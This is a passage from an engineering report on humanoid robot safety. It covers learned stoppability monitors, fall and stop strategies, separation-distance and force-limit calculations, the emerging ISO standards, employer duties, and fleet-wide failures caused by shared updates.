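|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | PRISM, 54 runs | 7,339 | 94.3% | 87.9% |
| Simulation | Even sampling, 30 runs | 7,212 | 96.4% | 78.3% |
| Simulation | Even sampling, 54 runs | 12,564 | 94.8% | 89.2% |
| Real G1 | PRISM, 33 runs | 4,099 | 70.0% | 94.1% |
| Real G1 | Even sampling, 20 runs | 4,169 | 82.2% | 88.7% |
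| Real G1 | Even sampling, 33 runs | 6,820 | 77.3% | 93.3% |

The last column matters most for safety, because when the network misses an unstoppable state, it wrongly predicts a successful stop. In simulation, PRISM missed about 12% of these states. It nearly matched even sampling on the same number of runs while using 42% fewer simulated stops. Its lead over the 30-run version may come partly from having more runs to learn from.

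The test states for the real G1 came from five new runs of the physical robot, but the stops took place in the simulator. The 94.1% therefore measures how well the network predicts the outcome in the simulator, not how often a real G1 stays upright. The network also labelled 30% of the stoppable states as unstoppable.

Changing the threshold trades one kind of error for the other. In a separate simulated test, lowering it from 0.57 to 0.47 raised the share of unstoppable states identified from 81.5% to 99.4%, but cut the share of stoppable states identified from 98.9% to 62.1%. At 0.47, the monitor would therefore raise false alarms in more than a third of stoppable states. Under the definition above, a lower threshold should make the monitor less cautious, so the score in this test apparently measures danger rather than safety. Sun and colleagues haven't yet connected the monitor to the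 robot's stop, so nobody knows how much work a robot would get done with it.

Most of the failures in this task were not falls either. Typically, the robot's upper body hit something during the stop while its legs stood still, and the risk peaked when the robot was picking up or putting down the object. The network did much worse when the simulated floor had more grip, a change a warehouse could cause by laying rubber mats. The robot's feet no longer slid a little as it braked, so its momentum tipped it over their edges. The share of unstoppable states rose from 30.5% to 36.8%, and the network identified only 74.7% of them, down from 88.8%.

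### Choosing between a stop and a fall

*Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value* (Long, Abbeel and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called Safe-Stop that chooses between an upright stop and a softened fall. One network estimates the robot's chance of stopping upright. Another, trained in simulation on the robot's height, tilt and speed, estimates how close it is to falling. When a stop command arrives, the robot tries to stay upright only if both estimates were favourable in each of the last five checks, which together take about a tenth of a second. Otherwise its joints go into damping, where they resist movement but don't hold a position, and the robot sinks to the ground. The checks run continuously, so the decision adds no delay.

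The upright stop worked in 96.4% of 179,650 simulated attempts that started from recorded human movements. It succeeded more than 94% of the time at speeds below 2 metres a second, but was much less reliable between 2 and 3 metres a second. This fits the capture-point calculation, which shows that the robot would have to step 53 to 80 cm ahead to stop at those speeds.

In another simulation, 797 of 16,161 upright stops ended in failure. Safe-Stop would have approved only 31 of those, but it would also have rejected 1,491 stops that succeeded. Always trying to stay upright would have led to 797 falls, while Safe-Stop would have led to 2,288, nearly all of them softened. This is an improvement only if a softened fall is much less dangerous to people nearby than a failed stop, which Long and colleagues didn't measure. Requiring both estimates to agree still let through 18.5% of the stops that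 failed when the movements were unlike those in training.

Long and colleagues also triggered 150 stops on a real G1, near the most dangerous moment in each of five recorded movements. Failures occurred in 3, 1 and 1 out of 30 trials on the three easiest movements, and in 28 out of 30 on the hardest. For the remaining movement, they report 1 out of 30 in one place and 50% in another. They didn't record the robot's pose, so they inferred falls from the networks' own estimates. This makes the trials weak evidence that the networks can recognise a fall.

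### Why a prediction can't replace a failure rate

Sun and colleagues argue that identifying more than 99% of unstoppable states meets the requirements of SIL 2, the middle of three safety integrity levels for machinery. SIL 2 does allow a safety function that rarely has to act to fail in fewer than one case in 100. But machine safety functions usually count as frequently used, and SIL 2 allows those fewer than one dangerous failure in a million hours. Converting a percentage of correct predictions in a simulator into an hourly rate requires knowing how often the robot gets into dangerous states and how often somebody tries to stop it there.

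A contactor's failure rate applies across factories because the part wears out in much the same way everywhere, but a network's error rate applies only to conditions like those in its test. PRISM's error rate rose sharply when the floor changed. The monitor may also share sensors and a computer with the software it checks, so a faulty tilt sensor could make the robot lose its balance and also keep the monitor from detecting the problem. Even if the monitor's prediction is correct, the fallback controller may still fail.

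Extensive testing could in principle supply the missing failure rate. To show with 95% confidence that a stop function fails dangerously less than once in a million hours, a company would need about three million hours without a dangerous failure. A fleet of 1,000 robots running day and night would reach that in about four months. During that time, the company could not change any software that might affect the stop, and the robots would need to receive enough real stop commands to test it.

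Three of the Siemens engineers worked on both PRISM and the later study of the G1 cell. They now take the more cautious and more convincing position that a learned monitor can reduce the remaining risk but can't by itself support a certified failure rate. According to Mint, an expert panel at the International Organization for Standardization is studying what happens when humanoids lose stability and expects to publish a standard by mid-2028.

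### Robots that collapse, sit down or roll

Some makers accept that their robots will fall and try to control how. Neura Robotics' 4NE1, which weighs 176 pounds (80 kg), tries to regain its balance if, for example, a knee stops responding. If it can't, it collapses onto itself, according to founder David Reger. A robot that topples stiffly can hit someone as far away as its own height, while one that folds up lands mostly where it stood. AgiBot recommends one metre of clear space around its X2, which would be too little for a stiff fall because the robot is 1.31 metres tall.

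A controlled collapse still needs working motors and software, and it doesn't protect a person crouching at the robot's feet. Damping is simpler. Short-circuiting a motor's windings makes the motor resist turning even without power, so engineers can soften a fall without relying on software. AgiBot's X2 has a damping mode, which the company says makes the robot collapse slowly. The robot can still fall on someone, though less violently.

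Sitting down is the only one of these methods that could give a humanoid a true category 1 stop. The robot moves under power into a position that is stable without power, and the power then goes off. The X2 can shut down this way, but it needs a bench 35 to 40 cm high, and either a backrest or a person holding its handle to keep it from tipping over once its joints go limp. A robot in a warehouse lane won't have a bench, but it could come to a balanced standstill and then kneel or squat until its body rests on the floor. That wouldn't help in the first second, but it would shorten the time that everyone nearby depends on the robot's balance.

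Wheeled bases avoid most of the problem. Dexmate, a company in the San Francisco Bay Area, puts the battery and electronics of its robots in the base, and its co-founder Yuzhe Qin told Mint that they "will not fall". In its manual for the wheeled G2, AgiBot can therefore give the conventional advice to press the emergency stop before maintenance so that the robot can't move. Qin's claim is a little too strong, because a wheeled robot can tip forwards if it brakes harder than

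$$a=\frac{gb}{h}$$

where $b$ is the distance from the centre of mass to the front edge of the base. If $b$ is 30 cm, lifting a load that raises the centre of mass from 50 cm to one metre halves the limit from 5.9 to 2.9 metres per second squared. The arms also need brakes so that they don't drop when the power goes off. These are familiar problems that engineers already know how to test for, and the price of avoiding the harder one is that the robot can't climb stairs.

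### Who can reach the stop and recognise it

In early 2026, a humanoid danced into a table at a hot-pot restaurant in Cupertino, California, and knocked off plates and chopsticks. An employee said somebody had accidentally switched on a more vigorous dance (Ngo, 2026, *Dancing humanoid robot loses control, knocks over tableware at Haidilao*). Haidilao, the restaurant chain, said the robot wasn't malfunctioning and had been too close to the table because of a guest's request (eWeek, *Dancing Robot Goes Haywire at California Restaurant, Sends Plates and Food Flying*). Both accounts can be true, and in either case the robot was doing a dance that people had programmed and the staff couldn't make it stop.

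Three restaurant employees held the robot by a strap at its neck while its legs kept marching. Jacobs's *Watch this restaurant robot malfunction and scatter tableware during live performance* reports that one of them was also looking at her phone, apparently for the controls in the robot's app. The Daily Beast's *restaurant staff struggle to restrain dancing robot causing dining room chaos* describes a remote control instead. Fox Business' *Restaurant robot goes haywire, sends tableware flying* reports that the robot carried on for about another minute. Nobody was hurt. NBC's technology analyst Joanna Stern said such a robot should have an emergency stop, but the staff didn't seem to know how to use it.

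The robot was apparently an AgiBot X2, according to The American Bazaar, which cites TechCrunch. If so, its emergency stop was a combination of three buttons, L1, R1 and Create, on a PlayStation controller. Pressing Create, L1 and the circle button makes the same robot blow a kiss. An employee who had never practised the emergency stop combination would be unlikely to find it while holding on to a flailing robot.

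Using it might also have made things worse. The X2 weighs about 35 kg and would have gone limp in the hands of three people, beside a table where guests cook in hot broth. KTVU's *Dancing robot won't stop routine at Cupertino hot pot restaurant* reports that the robot froze in the middle of a dance move. That doesn't match the collapse AgiBot describes, so the staff probably stopped it some other way.

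One viewer asked online why the robot didn't have a big red button on its back. Some legged robots do. Rainbow Robotics' *emergency stop procedures* describes a four-legged robot with a stop button on its rear that puts the joints into strong damping. Such a button would have helped in Cupertino, where three people already had their hands on the robot. It is less useful to someone the robot is walking towards, who would have to get past its arms to reach the button. Rainbow Robotics also tells users to allow up to about a metre for safety stops on flat ground, and more on slopes.

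A button on a wall or a worker's belt avoids that danger but needs a wireless link to the robot. In the Siemens cell, the robot stops if the link fails. AgiBot warns X2 owners that a low battery in the remote control can prevent them from changing modes and cause the robot to tip over. A site that relies on a remote control therefore has to keep it charged and make sure somebody nearby is carrying it. Visitors won't have a remote control, so they need a button they can recognise without training. Factories have long used a red button on a yellow background for this. Each button should also show whether it stops one robot or the whole fleet.

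People nearby also have to be able to tell that a stop has worked. An industrial arm without power can't start again by itself, but a humanoid that has made a balanced stop looks like one that is about to take a step. Requiring a person to reset the robot, as Siemens did, prevents it from restarting unexpectedly, and a light on its body could show that it is waiting to be reset. The instructions for cancelling a stop also have to be clear. According to one page of the X2 manual, the buttons that cancel an emergency stop put the robot into a sitting pose, but according to another, they make it stand.

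Staff can't easily practice an emergency stop that makes the robot collapse. AgiBot advises using the stop only in real emergencies, which protects the robot but means that staff may press the buttons for the first time when someone is in danger. A restaurant could rehearse safely with the robot hanging from a hoist, as AgiBot recommends for one way of starting it up.

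## Working near people in factories and warehouses

An emergency stop works only if somebody notices the danger and reaches the button in time. The surprised worker in the warehouse lane needed about a second to react, and the robot covered a metre in that second. Employers therefore rely mainly on protections that don't require a human decision. A barrier can keep people away from the robot, a sensor can stop it when someone comes close, and limits on force can make a collision too gentle to injure anyone.

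### Barriers

A fence protects people whatever the robot's software does, as long as the fence can withstand a falling robot and nobody can open the gate while the robot is working. Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World* says the company gave its humanoid, Digit, a category 1 stop and a handheld pendant that lets a customer's staff intervene, but decided that these couldn't guarantee the safety of people nearby. Every humanoid it has deployed therefore works behind physical barriers. Mint reports that Digits at one car-parts factory work inside a Plexiglas cage.

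Barriers take up floor space and cancel much of the advantage of a human shape. In TecnoAndroid's *Digit 5 di Agility Robotics si accovaccia per evitare gli urti*, Pras Velagapudi, Agility's chief technology officer, says a cage isn't practical for some jobs, such as stacking goods on a pallet that a worker has to replace when it is full or walking down aisles where people are working.

### Keeping a safe distance

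Without a fence, a site can use speed and separation monitoring, which slows or stops a robot according to its distance from people. ISO 13855, the standard on where to place safety devices, gives engineers a formula for the minimum distance:

$$S=K\cdot T+C$$

Here $K$ is the speed at which a person approaches, $T$ is the time from detecting the person until the machine is at rest, and $C$ allows for how far someone can reach past the sensor before it detects them. Engineers normally use 1.6 metres a second for $K$, a brisk walk. The G1 in the Siemens cell had a worst-case $T$ of about 1.1 seconds, during which a person would cover

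$$1.6\times 1.1=1.76\text{ m}$$

This assumes that the machine stays in one place. A humanoid walking towards the person at 0.5 metres a second could cover another 0.55 metres, bringing the total to 2.31 metres before adding $C$. The Siemens cell measured 3 by 1.5 metres, so the robot would have to begin stopping while the person was farther away than the width of the cell. For a sensor that scans across the floor, $C$ is typically at least 0.85 metres, about an arm's length. Adding 0.85 metres brings the distance to 3.16 metres, which is longer than the cell.

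| Robot's speed towards the person | Distance before adding C | Distance with C = 0.85 m |
|---|---|---|
| Standing still | 1.76 m | 2.61 m |
| 0.5 m/s | 2.31 m | 3.16 m |
| 1 m/s | 2.86 m | 3.71 m |
| 1.5 m/s | 3.41 m | 4.26 m |

The figures slightly overstate the distance needed because a robot slows down before it stops. A robot braking steadily from 0.5 metres a second would cover about 0.3 metres instead of 0.55. But the person's walking accounts for most of the total distance, so only stopping the robot sooner would reduce it much. The table also uses the same stopping time at every speed, although a fast-walking humanoid would probably need longer to stop.

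In the warehouse lane, the worker stepped out two metres ahead of a robot walking at one metre a second. The table gives a minimum distance of 2.86 metres at that speed, so the worker was already too close when the robot's sensors could first detect them. A better sensor on the robot can't solve this, because the rack blocks its view. Either the robot has to slow down before every blind corner, or a sensor elsewhere has to cover the area behind the rack.

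A humanoid can also topple after it stops, which the formula ignores because it assumes that a machine at rest is harmless. Agility's new Digit 5 is 1.81 metres tall and could reach about that far if it fell stiffly. Adding this to the 2.31 metres gives more than four metres, which is wider than many aisles. *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards* (Prather and Keller, 2025), the report of a study group at the engineering association IEEE, proposes that future rules include safe-fall zones and controlled stances for robots with people nearby.

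Humanoids are also hard to make safe around people because they have to touch things. Melonee Wise, then Agility's chief product officer, said at a trade show that wheeled warehouse robots stay safe by stopping for anything that gets too close, but a humanoid that did the same would stop for every tote it was about to pick up (Tech Briefs, 2025). A humanoid's safety system has to tell a person from a tote, and such a system is much harder to certify than a scanner that detects any object.

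### Making contact harmless

Power and force limiting allows a robot to touch people but keeps the force and pressure of the contact below injury limits. Engineers developed it for collaborative robots, which are mostly small robotic arms that work next to people. The technical specification ISO/TS 15066 lists limits for 29 points on the body. A robot may press on a person's chest with up to 140 newtons, about the weight of 14 kg, and may briefly hit it with twice that force. The limit for the face is 65 newtons, with no higher limit for brief impacts.

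The specification also shows how to convert a force limit into a speed limit. It treats the collision as two masses with a spring between them, where the spring represents the softness of the body. If $F$ is the force limit, $k$ is the stiffness of the spring, and $m_p$ and $m_r$ are the masses of the body part and the robot, the highest safe speed is

$$v=\frac{F}{\sqrt{\mu k}},\qquad \frac{1}{\mu}=\frac{1}{m_p}+\frac{1}{m_r}$$

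For a brief blow to the chest, $F$ is 280 newtons, $k$ is 25,000 newtons per metre and $m_p$ is 40 kg. A light robot arm with an effective mass of 5 kg could move at up to 0.84 metres a second. Digit 5 weighs 129 kg, and if its whole body moved as one mass, its limit would be 0.32 metres a second. That is far below a normal walking pace, though joints that give way on contact would raise the limit.

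A falling humanoid can't stay within the limits. The chest limit corresponds to about 1.6 joules, and an 80 kg humanoid releases about 700 joules when it falls. Even if only 1% of that energy went into someone's chest, it would be more than four times the limit.

Even when a humanoid stays upright, the number of ways it could make contact with people makes its work hard to assess. An engineer who installs a collaborative arm can list the places where it might hit or trap somebody and measure the force at each. A humanoid can hit people with its hands, elbows, knees, head or the corner of a tote, and can trap fingers between its thigh and body. Because a learned movement doesn't follow a fixed path, the engineer can't rule out many of these contacts in advance. Prather and Keller also note that nearly all humanoids (the exceptions are those from 1X and Clone) have a shell of metal, carbon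 fibre or hard plastic, which concentrates force on a small area.

Brad Porter, founder of the robot maker Cobot, told Mint that people should keep the risks in perspective because his company's robots move at walking speed and don't grip hard. The calculation supports him on arms and hands, where low speed and low strength greatly reduce the risk. But his robots have wheeled bases, so he doesn't have to deal with a heavy body falling over.

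### Digit 5 and cooperative safety

Wise distinguished collaborative safety, in which a person and a robot can handle the same object at the same time, from cooperative safety, in which they can share a space but don't touch the same things. Cooperative safety relies on distance to avoid most of the danger from the robot's force. Wise said in 2025 that no humanoid, including her own company's, had achieved cooperative safety.

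In September 2026, Agility unveiled Digit 5, a humanoid robot designed to work safely alongside people. The headline of Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026) states that it can do so, but the article presents this only as the purpose of the design. According to techAU's *Agility Robotics lifts the cage*, Digit 5 uses an AI model and several sensors to look for people. It can then walk around them, stop or sit down, and it signals its next move with lights and sounds. If somebody gets too close, a separate safety controller triggers the response.

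Velagapudi told TecnoAndroid that Digit 5's response depends on the kind of human presence it detects. The robot steps aside or waits for a person at a distance, and can sit if the person comes very close. Sitting reduces the risk of a fall, but it takes time. If it took two seconds, a worker could walk 3.2 metres towards the robot in that time, so the robot would have to start before the worker was close. It might also be holding a 23 kg load, and it would block the aisle once seated.

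Velagapudi described the sensors only as a few vision-based types, and said that Agility was still building its safety case, the documented argument that the robot is safe enough. In March 2026, Agility said it was on track to deliver the first cooperatively safe humanoid that year. It now plans to give some customers early access in the first half of 2027 and to begin general sales by the end of 2027, so no customer's experience with the new robot can yet support Agility's claims.

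Agility has also recruited Fort Robotics, a Philadelphia company that makes safety controllers. Koetsier (2026), in *Agility Robotics Wants To Make 500 Humanoid Robots Safe, Not Just One*, describes a pendant that stops a robot and a system that gives Digit information from beyond its own sensors. Samuel Reeves, Fort's chief executive, told Mint that outside devices can send a robot a person's location and pose. A camera above the rack could warn the robot about the worker in the lane before its own sensors detect them.

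However, outside sensors add the delay of a communication link to $T$. If a message took the full 192 milliseconds that the wireless link in the Siemens cell allows, a worker would walk another 31 cm before the robot received it. A robot that relies on outside cameras also has to slow down in areas outside their view, or whenever the link fails.

### What independent bodies have certified

No humanoid had a functional-safety certification in late 2025, according to Control Design's *When will humanoid robots be safe enough for the manufacturing floor?* (2025). Agility has not announced one for Digit 5, though it expects the robot to carry a CE mark. For many products, that mark is the maker's own declaration that they meet European law, not an independent assessment. Gend's company blog post *Meet your robotic coworker* reports that an earlier Digit passed a safety inspection recognised by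 the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) at an e-commerce site. Even if it did, that robot worked behind barriers, by Agility's own account.

Independent bodies have certified other kinds of fenceless robots. Mantis Robotics (2026) announced that the testing company SGS Fimko had certified its MR-1 arm to ISO 10218-1 and ISO 13849-1, with safety functions at performance level d, the second-highest. The arm senses people approaching and adjusts its speed, which can reach 10 metres a second. Mantis presents this as a foundation for safe humanoids. The certification shows that an inspector can approve a sensor that detects people and slows a fast robot. But the MR-1 is an arm with a reach of 90 cm that can't fall on anyone, so its certificate doesn't address the risk of a humanoid falling on someone.

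Koetsier (2026), in *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder*, reports that makers plan to have humanoids working without cages well before the rules are ready, possibly within 18 months. He also warns that a polished demonstration doesn't show how a robot behaves in rare and confusing situations. Erikk Cass of iMerit, which sells AI training data for such situations, thinks humanoid makers are about a decade behind driverless-car companies in collecting and learning from them. Cass has a commercial interest in this claim, but driverless cars did need years of testing on public roads, and humanoids have no comparable record around people.

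### Whether safety software should share the robot's AI

Michael Bearman argues in EHS Today's *Why AI Should Never Be Responsible for Warehouse Safety* that AI can choose a robot's route but must not decide whether it stops for a worker. SupplyChainBrain has introduced him as chief administrative officer of Vecna Robotics, which makes wheeled warehouse robots. His main reason is that nobody can know how an AI model will behave in every situation. The kind of mistake that is an inconvenience in a chatbot, such as an invented fact, could kill someone in a 3,000-pound (1,360 kg) vehicle. He wants a separate safety layer that follows fixed rules about distance, speed and sensor readings, and keeps working when the AI misreads a scene or its software crashes.

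Other engineers have proposed similar designs. The hardware maker NexCom is working on running safety software for humanoids on a separate controller, according to Control Design, much as factories already use a dedicated safety controller for other machines. In *Runtime Safety Engineering for AI-Driven Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2026), Gianpiero Negri, who heads robotics safety at Amazon Robotics, proposes a "safety supervisor" for Amazon's mobile robots, software that checks the AI while the robot is working. He points out that older safety standards assume engineers have specified a machine's entire behaviour in advance, which they can't do with a learned model. His framework is still in development.

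Nvidia takes a different view. Its Halos platform, for which Agility is the first launch partner, combines safety software with chips that also run the robot's AI. According to Business Report, Halos is meant to use sensors on and around the robot so that one system can intervene if another misreads the situation. It also covers testing before deployment and monitoring afterwards. Amit Goel, who runs Nvidia's robotics partnerships, told Mint that the "safety brain" and the "functional brain" need to communicate often and share more context. The aim is to stop the robot only when conditions are dangerous.

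The case for sharing information between the task software and the safety system is strongest for a robot that has to touch things. Suppose Digit reaches towards a conveyor and a sensor detects an object ahead. Without information about the task, the safety system has to stop the robot. With information from the task software, it could identify the object as the conveyor and let the robot continue. But if the task software has misclassified a worker bending over the conveyor as part of the machine, the safety system makes the same mistake. Having two systems doesn't help much if both depend on the same cameras or on similar training data.

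Bearman and Goel therefore disagree mainly about whether the task software should ever be able to cancel a stop ordered by the safety system. One compromise is to let the software add restrictions but never remove them. It could slow the robot or stop it earlier, but it couldn't cancel a stop that an independent sensor had triggered. The drawback is that the robot would sometimes stop for a harmless object.

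Goel's argument is persuasive on how a humanoid should stop. The safety system needs data on posture and load from the rest of the robot to choose between standing still, stepping and sitting. Bearman has the better case on whether the robot should stop for a person, until somebody can show how often the AI gets that decision wrong.

### Which standards apply

ISO 10218 is the main international standard for industrial robots. Part 1 covers the robot, and Part 2 covers its application and the cell around it. The 2025 edition was the first major revision since 2011. According to The Robot Report's *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul* (2025), it makes functional-safety requirements explicit, adds cybersecurity requirements and incorporates the collaborative-robot rules from ISO/TS 15066. The United States adopts ISO 10218 as R15.06, which the trade association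 A3 was updating when the new ISO edition came out.

None of these standards fully covers a humanoid. In its proposal for a new standard, ISO explained that ISO 10218 doesn't deal with the risks of a robot moving around, that ISO 3691-4 on driverless trucks excludes balancing robots, and that ISO 13482 on service robots doesn't apply in industry. An engineer could use ISO 10218 to assess a humanoid's arms but would have no suitable standard for assessing its legs.

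The US standard R15.08 for industrial mobile robots comes closest. It doesn't exclude legged robots, but Prather and Keller note that it covers tipping only when a load is too heavy or too far from the base. Bearman values the standard's second part because it requires a risk assessment for each site before the robots go in. He cites a New Jersey warehouse where a robot punctured a can of bear repellent in 2018. More than 50 workers needed treatment on site, and another 24 went to hospital. The robot had worked as designed, but nobody had considered what it might be carrying. The accident offers little evidence about AI, but it is a good reason to assess the whole site and not just the robot.

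The missing standard is ISO 25785-1, for robots that need active control to stay balanced. Carole Franklin, who directs standards at A3, described its progress in ZDNet Korea's *휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화* (2026). ISO approved the project in May 2025 and plans to publish the standard around May 2028. More than 120 experts from 17 countries are working on it. In June 2026, it was a committee draft, an early version that ISO's robotics committee reviews before a wider vote. It was still under review in September, according to TecnoAndroid.

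ISO's draft *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* leaves several gaps in its scope. It applies only to workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, so it would not cover the dancing robot in Cupertino. It also excludes freezer warehouses, dangerous loads such as acids, and robots whose speed and direction are solely under an operator's control. A robot that normally walks by itself would presumably still be covered during a remote takeover, but one that a person always drives would not. A second part, on installing these robots at a site, will come later.

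Companies that make the robots have a large role in writing the standard. Tech Briefs lists Kevin Reese of Agility as project leader and Federico Vicentini of Boston Dynamics among the leaders of the US delegation. These companies understand the machines better than almost anyone, but they have an interest in rules their own robots can meet. *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built*, by Novanta, a parts maker also involved in the work, explains that the group wants to define safe outcomes and let makers decide how to achieve them. This approach leaves room for better designs but requires reliable ways to test the outcomes, and none yet exists for balance.

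Until 2028, a company that wants to remove the barriers has to build its own safety case from standards written for other machines. Agility is also contributing to TR R15.108, a US technical report that could offer some guidance sooner. Franklin points out that standards aren't laws but that customers and regulators can in practice require them by demanding certificates.

### What the IEEE group found

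Prather and Keller's group brought together engineers and researchers to work out which standards humanoids need. Its findings cover classification, stability and interaction with people.

The group decided not to define "humanoid" because any definition would be too narrow or too broad to be useful. It recommends classifying all robots by what they can do, how they behave and where they work. As an example, it suggests five levels for how a robot responds to an emergency stop, a fault or a loss of power.

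| Level | Response |
|---|---|
| 0 | All power goes off immediately |
| 1 | Brakes absorb the robot's energy |
| 2 | The robot curls up to endanger a smaller area |
| 3 | The robot checks its surroundings and moves to a safe state |
| 4 | The robot always moves in such a way that a failure can't endanger anyone |

AgiBot's X2 is at level 0 when someone uses its emergency stop, while Neura's 4NE1 is designed to reach level 2 by collapsing onto itself. Digit 5's choice of responses seems to be an attempt at level 3. A level 4 robot might always hold a pose from which it would fall away from people, but this is hard to imagine in an aisle with workers on both sides. These levels are only a suggestion, but buyers could already use them to ask more precise questions than whether a robot has an emergency stop.

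The group considers stability the main obstacle to using humanoids near people. ISO 10218 requires performance level d for an industrial robot's most important safety functions. That level measures how often equipment fails, but a humanoid can fall without any part breaking, for example when it steps on a loose cable. The group therefore recommends borrowing from ISO 21448, a car standard that covers hazards in vehicles working as designed. It also wants standard tests in which robots are pushed, carry awkward loads, walk on slopes and fall on purpose. Safety standards could then set minimum scores.

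Existing rules on stopping also fit humanoids poorly. Most safety standards forbid a stop that creates new hazards, but a walking humanoid may need to take an extra step to stop, and that step could land on someone's foot. The group wants standards to specify which balancing movements are acceptable.

The group warns that a human shape leads people to expect human abilities. A worker might assume that a robot facing them has seen them. Technically safe movements, such as a sudden step or a fast swing of the arm, can also feel dangerous. A humanoid can even injure people without touching them, if it sets a faster pace that strains the muscles and joints of the workers who load and unload it. George Mason University's *Warehouse automation hasn't made workers safer* (2025) similarly reports that automation already in use changes the kinds of injury workers suffer.

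The group also expects more of remote supervisors where people are often nearby and the work is unpredictable. It wants them to follow the robot's surroundings, diagnose problems quickly and coordinate with the people there. This would probably help, but nobody could do it for twenty robots at once.

### Employers' duties and training

The Occupational Safety and Health Act already requires US employers to keep workplaces free from recognised hazards that are likely to cause death or serious harm, including those posed by humanoids. OSHA has no regulation specifically for robots, but it can use industry standards as evidence that a hazard is recognised. Makers and safety engineers have warned so often that humanoids can fall on people that an employer would struggle to argue the hazard was unknown.

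Buying a robot with good sensors doesn't transfer this duty to the maker. The law firm Morgan Lewis' *Using AI to Improve Safety* (2026) discusses AI tools that warn of hazards at work, and advises that an employer can't credibly escape responsibility because the system gave no alert. The same reasoning should apply to a robot that fails to detect a worker. (Whether the maker also has to pay for the injury is a separate question of liability.)

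OSHA's general rules on machines apply too. For example, before anyone repairs a machine that could start unexpectedly, the employer has to make sure that its energy sources are off and stay off. Staff first have to sit a humanoid down or hang it from a hoist, because it can fall on someone if it is switched off while standing. Bearman worries about moving a humanoid that has lost power, since it can weigh up to 150 pounds (68 kg). Digit 5 weighs nearly twice that, so a site should have lifting equipment ready in case a robot falls.

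Bearman also advises buyers to ask what training workers will need at launch and what new staff will get later. Workers need to know that a humanoid standing still may be about to move, how much space to leave in case it falls, and what its lights and sounds mean. They should also learn not to try to catch a falling robot, as many people would by instinct. Anyone who regularly crosses the robot's path needs this training, including cleaners and temporary staff.

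### Workers' authority and collective agreements

Morgan Lewis advises companies to make sure human supervisors and safety professionals keep the final authority to stop work. But the person nearest to a humanoid is often a picker or a forklift driver. Koetsier describes the Fort pendant as a device for a manager, who may be at the other end of the building. If a site wants workers to be able to protect themselves, it has to give them a stop they can reach and tell them they don't need permission to use it.

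Workers also need to know that stopping the robot won't get them into trouble. At the pace of the ZhaoFeng robots, a two-minute stop means about three fewer parts, which is trivial compared with an injury. A worker whose bonus depends on the line's output may still hesitate. Employers can remove that pressure by leaving such stops out of performance figures and treating false alarms as useful information about where the robot makes people nervous.

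Federal rules give American workers only limited protection for refusing dangerous work. They can refuse a task in good faith if they reasonably fear death or serious injury, there is no time to get an inspection, and the employer won't fix the problem when asked. This can help a worker who refuses to enter a robot's cell, but it is little use to someone who has two seconds to decide whether to press a stop button, for whom the employer's own rules matter more.

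US employers have to bargain over safety conditions where workers have a union. An agreement could give every worker the right to stop a robot, require the employer to show incident records to the union's safety representatives, and set conditions for removing the barriers. German law goes further by giving works councils, which employees elect, a say over health protection and over technology that can monitor staff. A humanoid's cameras record the people around it, so a works council could have a say on both grounds over a robot like the AEON at BMW's Leipzig plant.

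Unions have started to use this leverage, though jobs concern them at least as much as safety. In January 2026, the union at Hyundai Motor, which controls Boston Dynamics, said that none of the new robots would enter Hyundai's plants without an agreement between workers and management.

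## Faults that reach many robots at once

Barriers, sensors and stop buttons protect people from individual robots, and engineers usually assess robots one at a time. But the robots in a fleet run the same model, receive the same updates, share maps and a network, and take orders from the same accounts. A fault in any of these can affect every robot at once. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, and it can make a fleet much less safe than one would expect from testing a single robot.

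### Five hundred faults compared with one

Suppose 500 robots each break down once a year at random, and each repair takes a technician one hour. A breakdown happens every 17.5 hours on average, and two or more robots are out of action at the same time for only about 14 hours a year. Now suppose the robots never break down at random, but one faulty update disables all 500 within an hour. The table compares the two cases, assuming technicians work day and night.

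| | 500 independent faults in a year | One faulty update |
|---|---|---|
| Faults per robot | 1 | 1 |
| Average time between faults | 17.5 hours | 7 seconds |
| Repair work | 500 hours | 500 hours |
| Robot-hours lost with one technician | About 515 | About 125,000 |
| Robot-hours lost with ten technicians | About 500 | About 12,500 |

A buyer who looked only at the failure rate per robot couldn't tell these fleets apart. When faults are independent, engineers can also investigate the first one before most of the others happen. With the update, the last robot fails less than an hour after the first.

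Spare robots also give little protection against faults that have a common cause. If a site keeps two robots so that one can cover for the other, and each is out of action for one random hour a year, both will be out in the same hour about once in 8,760 years. If just 5% of failures have a cause that affects both robots, both will be out together about once every 20 years. Functional-safety engineers call the share of failures with a shared cause the beta factor. Adding a third robot with the same software would barely help.

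Robots that share a model can all fail at once even when nothing has broken. If a supplier puts shinier tape on its boxes and the model misjudges where to grip them, every robot will start dropping boxes on the same morning. *Networked Humanoid Intelligence* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on connected humanoids, describes three risks that a network adds: robots may act on outdated information, they may fail together because they depend on the same process, or one robot may pass an error to the others.

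### A bad update

The best-documented example of a bad update comes from office computers. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty file to computers running Windows and withdrew it about 80 minutes later. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million computers had crashed by then. Many couldn't restart properly to download the correction, so people had to repair them by hand. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) reports that it took until 29 July for about 99% of the company's Windows software to be back online. CrowdStrike's *Technical Details* explains that computers running Linux or macOS were unaffected because they don't use that file.

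An update that crashed the balancing software of walking humanoids would make them fall. An update to a learned model could cause a less obvious problem, in which the robots keep working but pass closer to people than before. A system that monitors only for software crashes wouldn't detect this.

The usual defence is to update a few machines first. CrowdStrike's *PIR Executive Summary* (2024) promises to do this, with closer monitoring and more gradual releases afterwards. How well it works depends on how often the fault appears. If a fault appears once in every $m$ robot-hours on average, the chance that $n$ robots reveal it within $t$ hours is

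$$P=1-e^{-nt/m}$$

| Trial | Fault every 10 robot-hours | Fault every 1,000 robot-hours |
|---|---|---|
| 5 robots for an hour | 39% | 0.5% |
| 5 robots for a day | Over 99.9% | 11% |
| 50 robots for two days | Over 99.9% | 91% |

A one-day trial with five robots catches an obvious fault but will probably miss a rarer one that would appear about every two hours across a fleet of 500. The trial robots also have to work in the same range of conditions as the rest of the fleet. PRISM, the network that predicts whether a humanoid can stop safely, became much less accurate on a floor with more grip, so a trial at one site with smooth floors could miss a problem that appears elsewhere.

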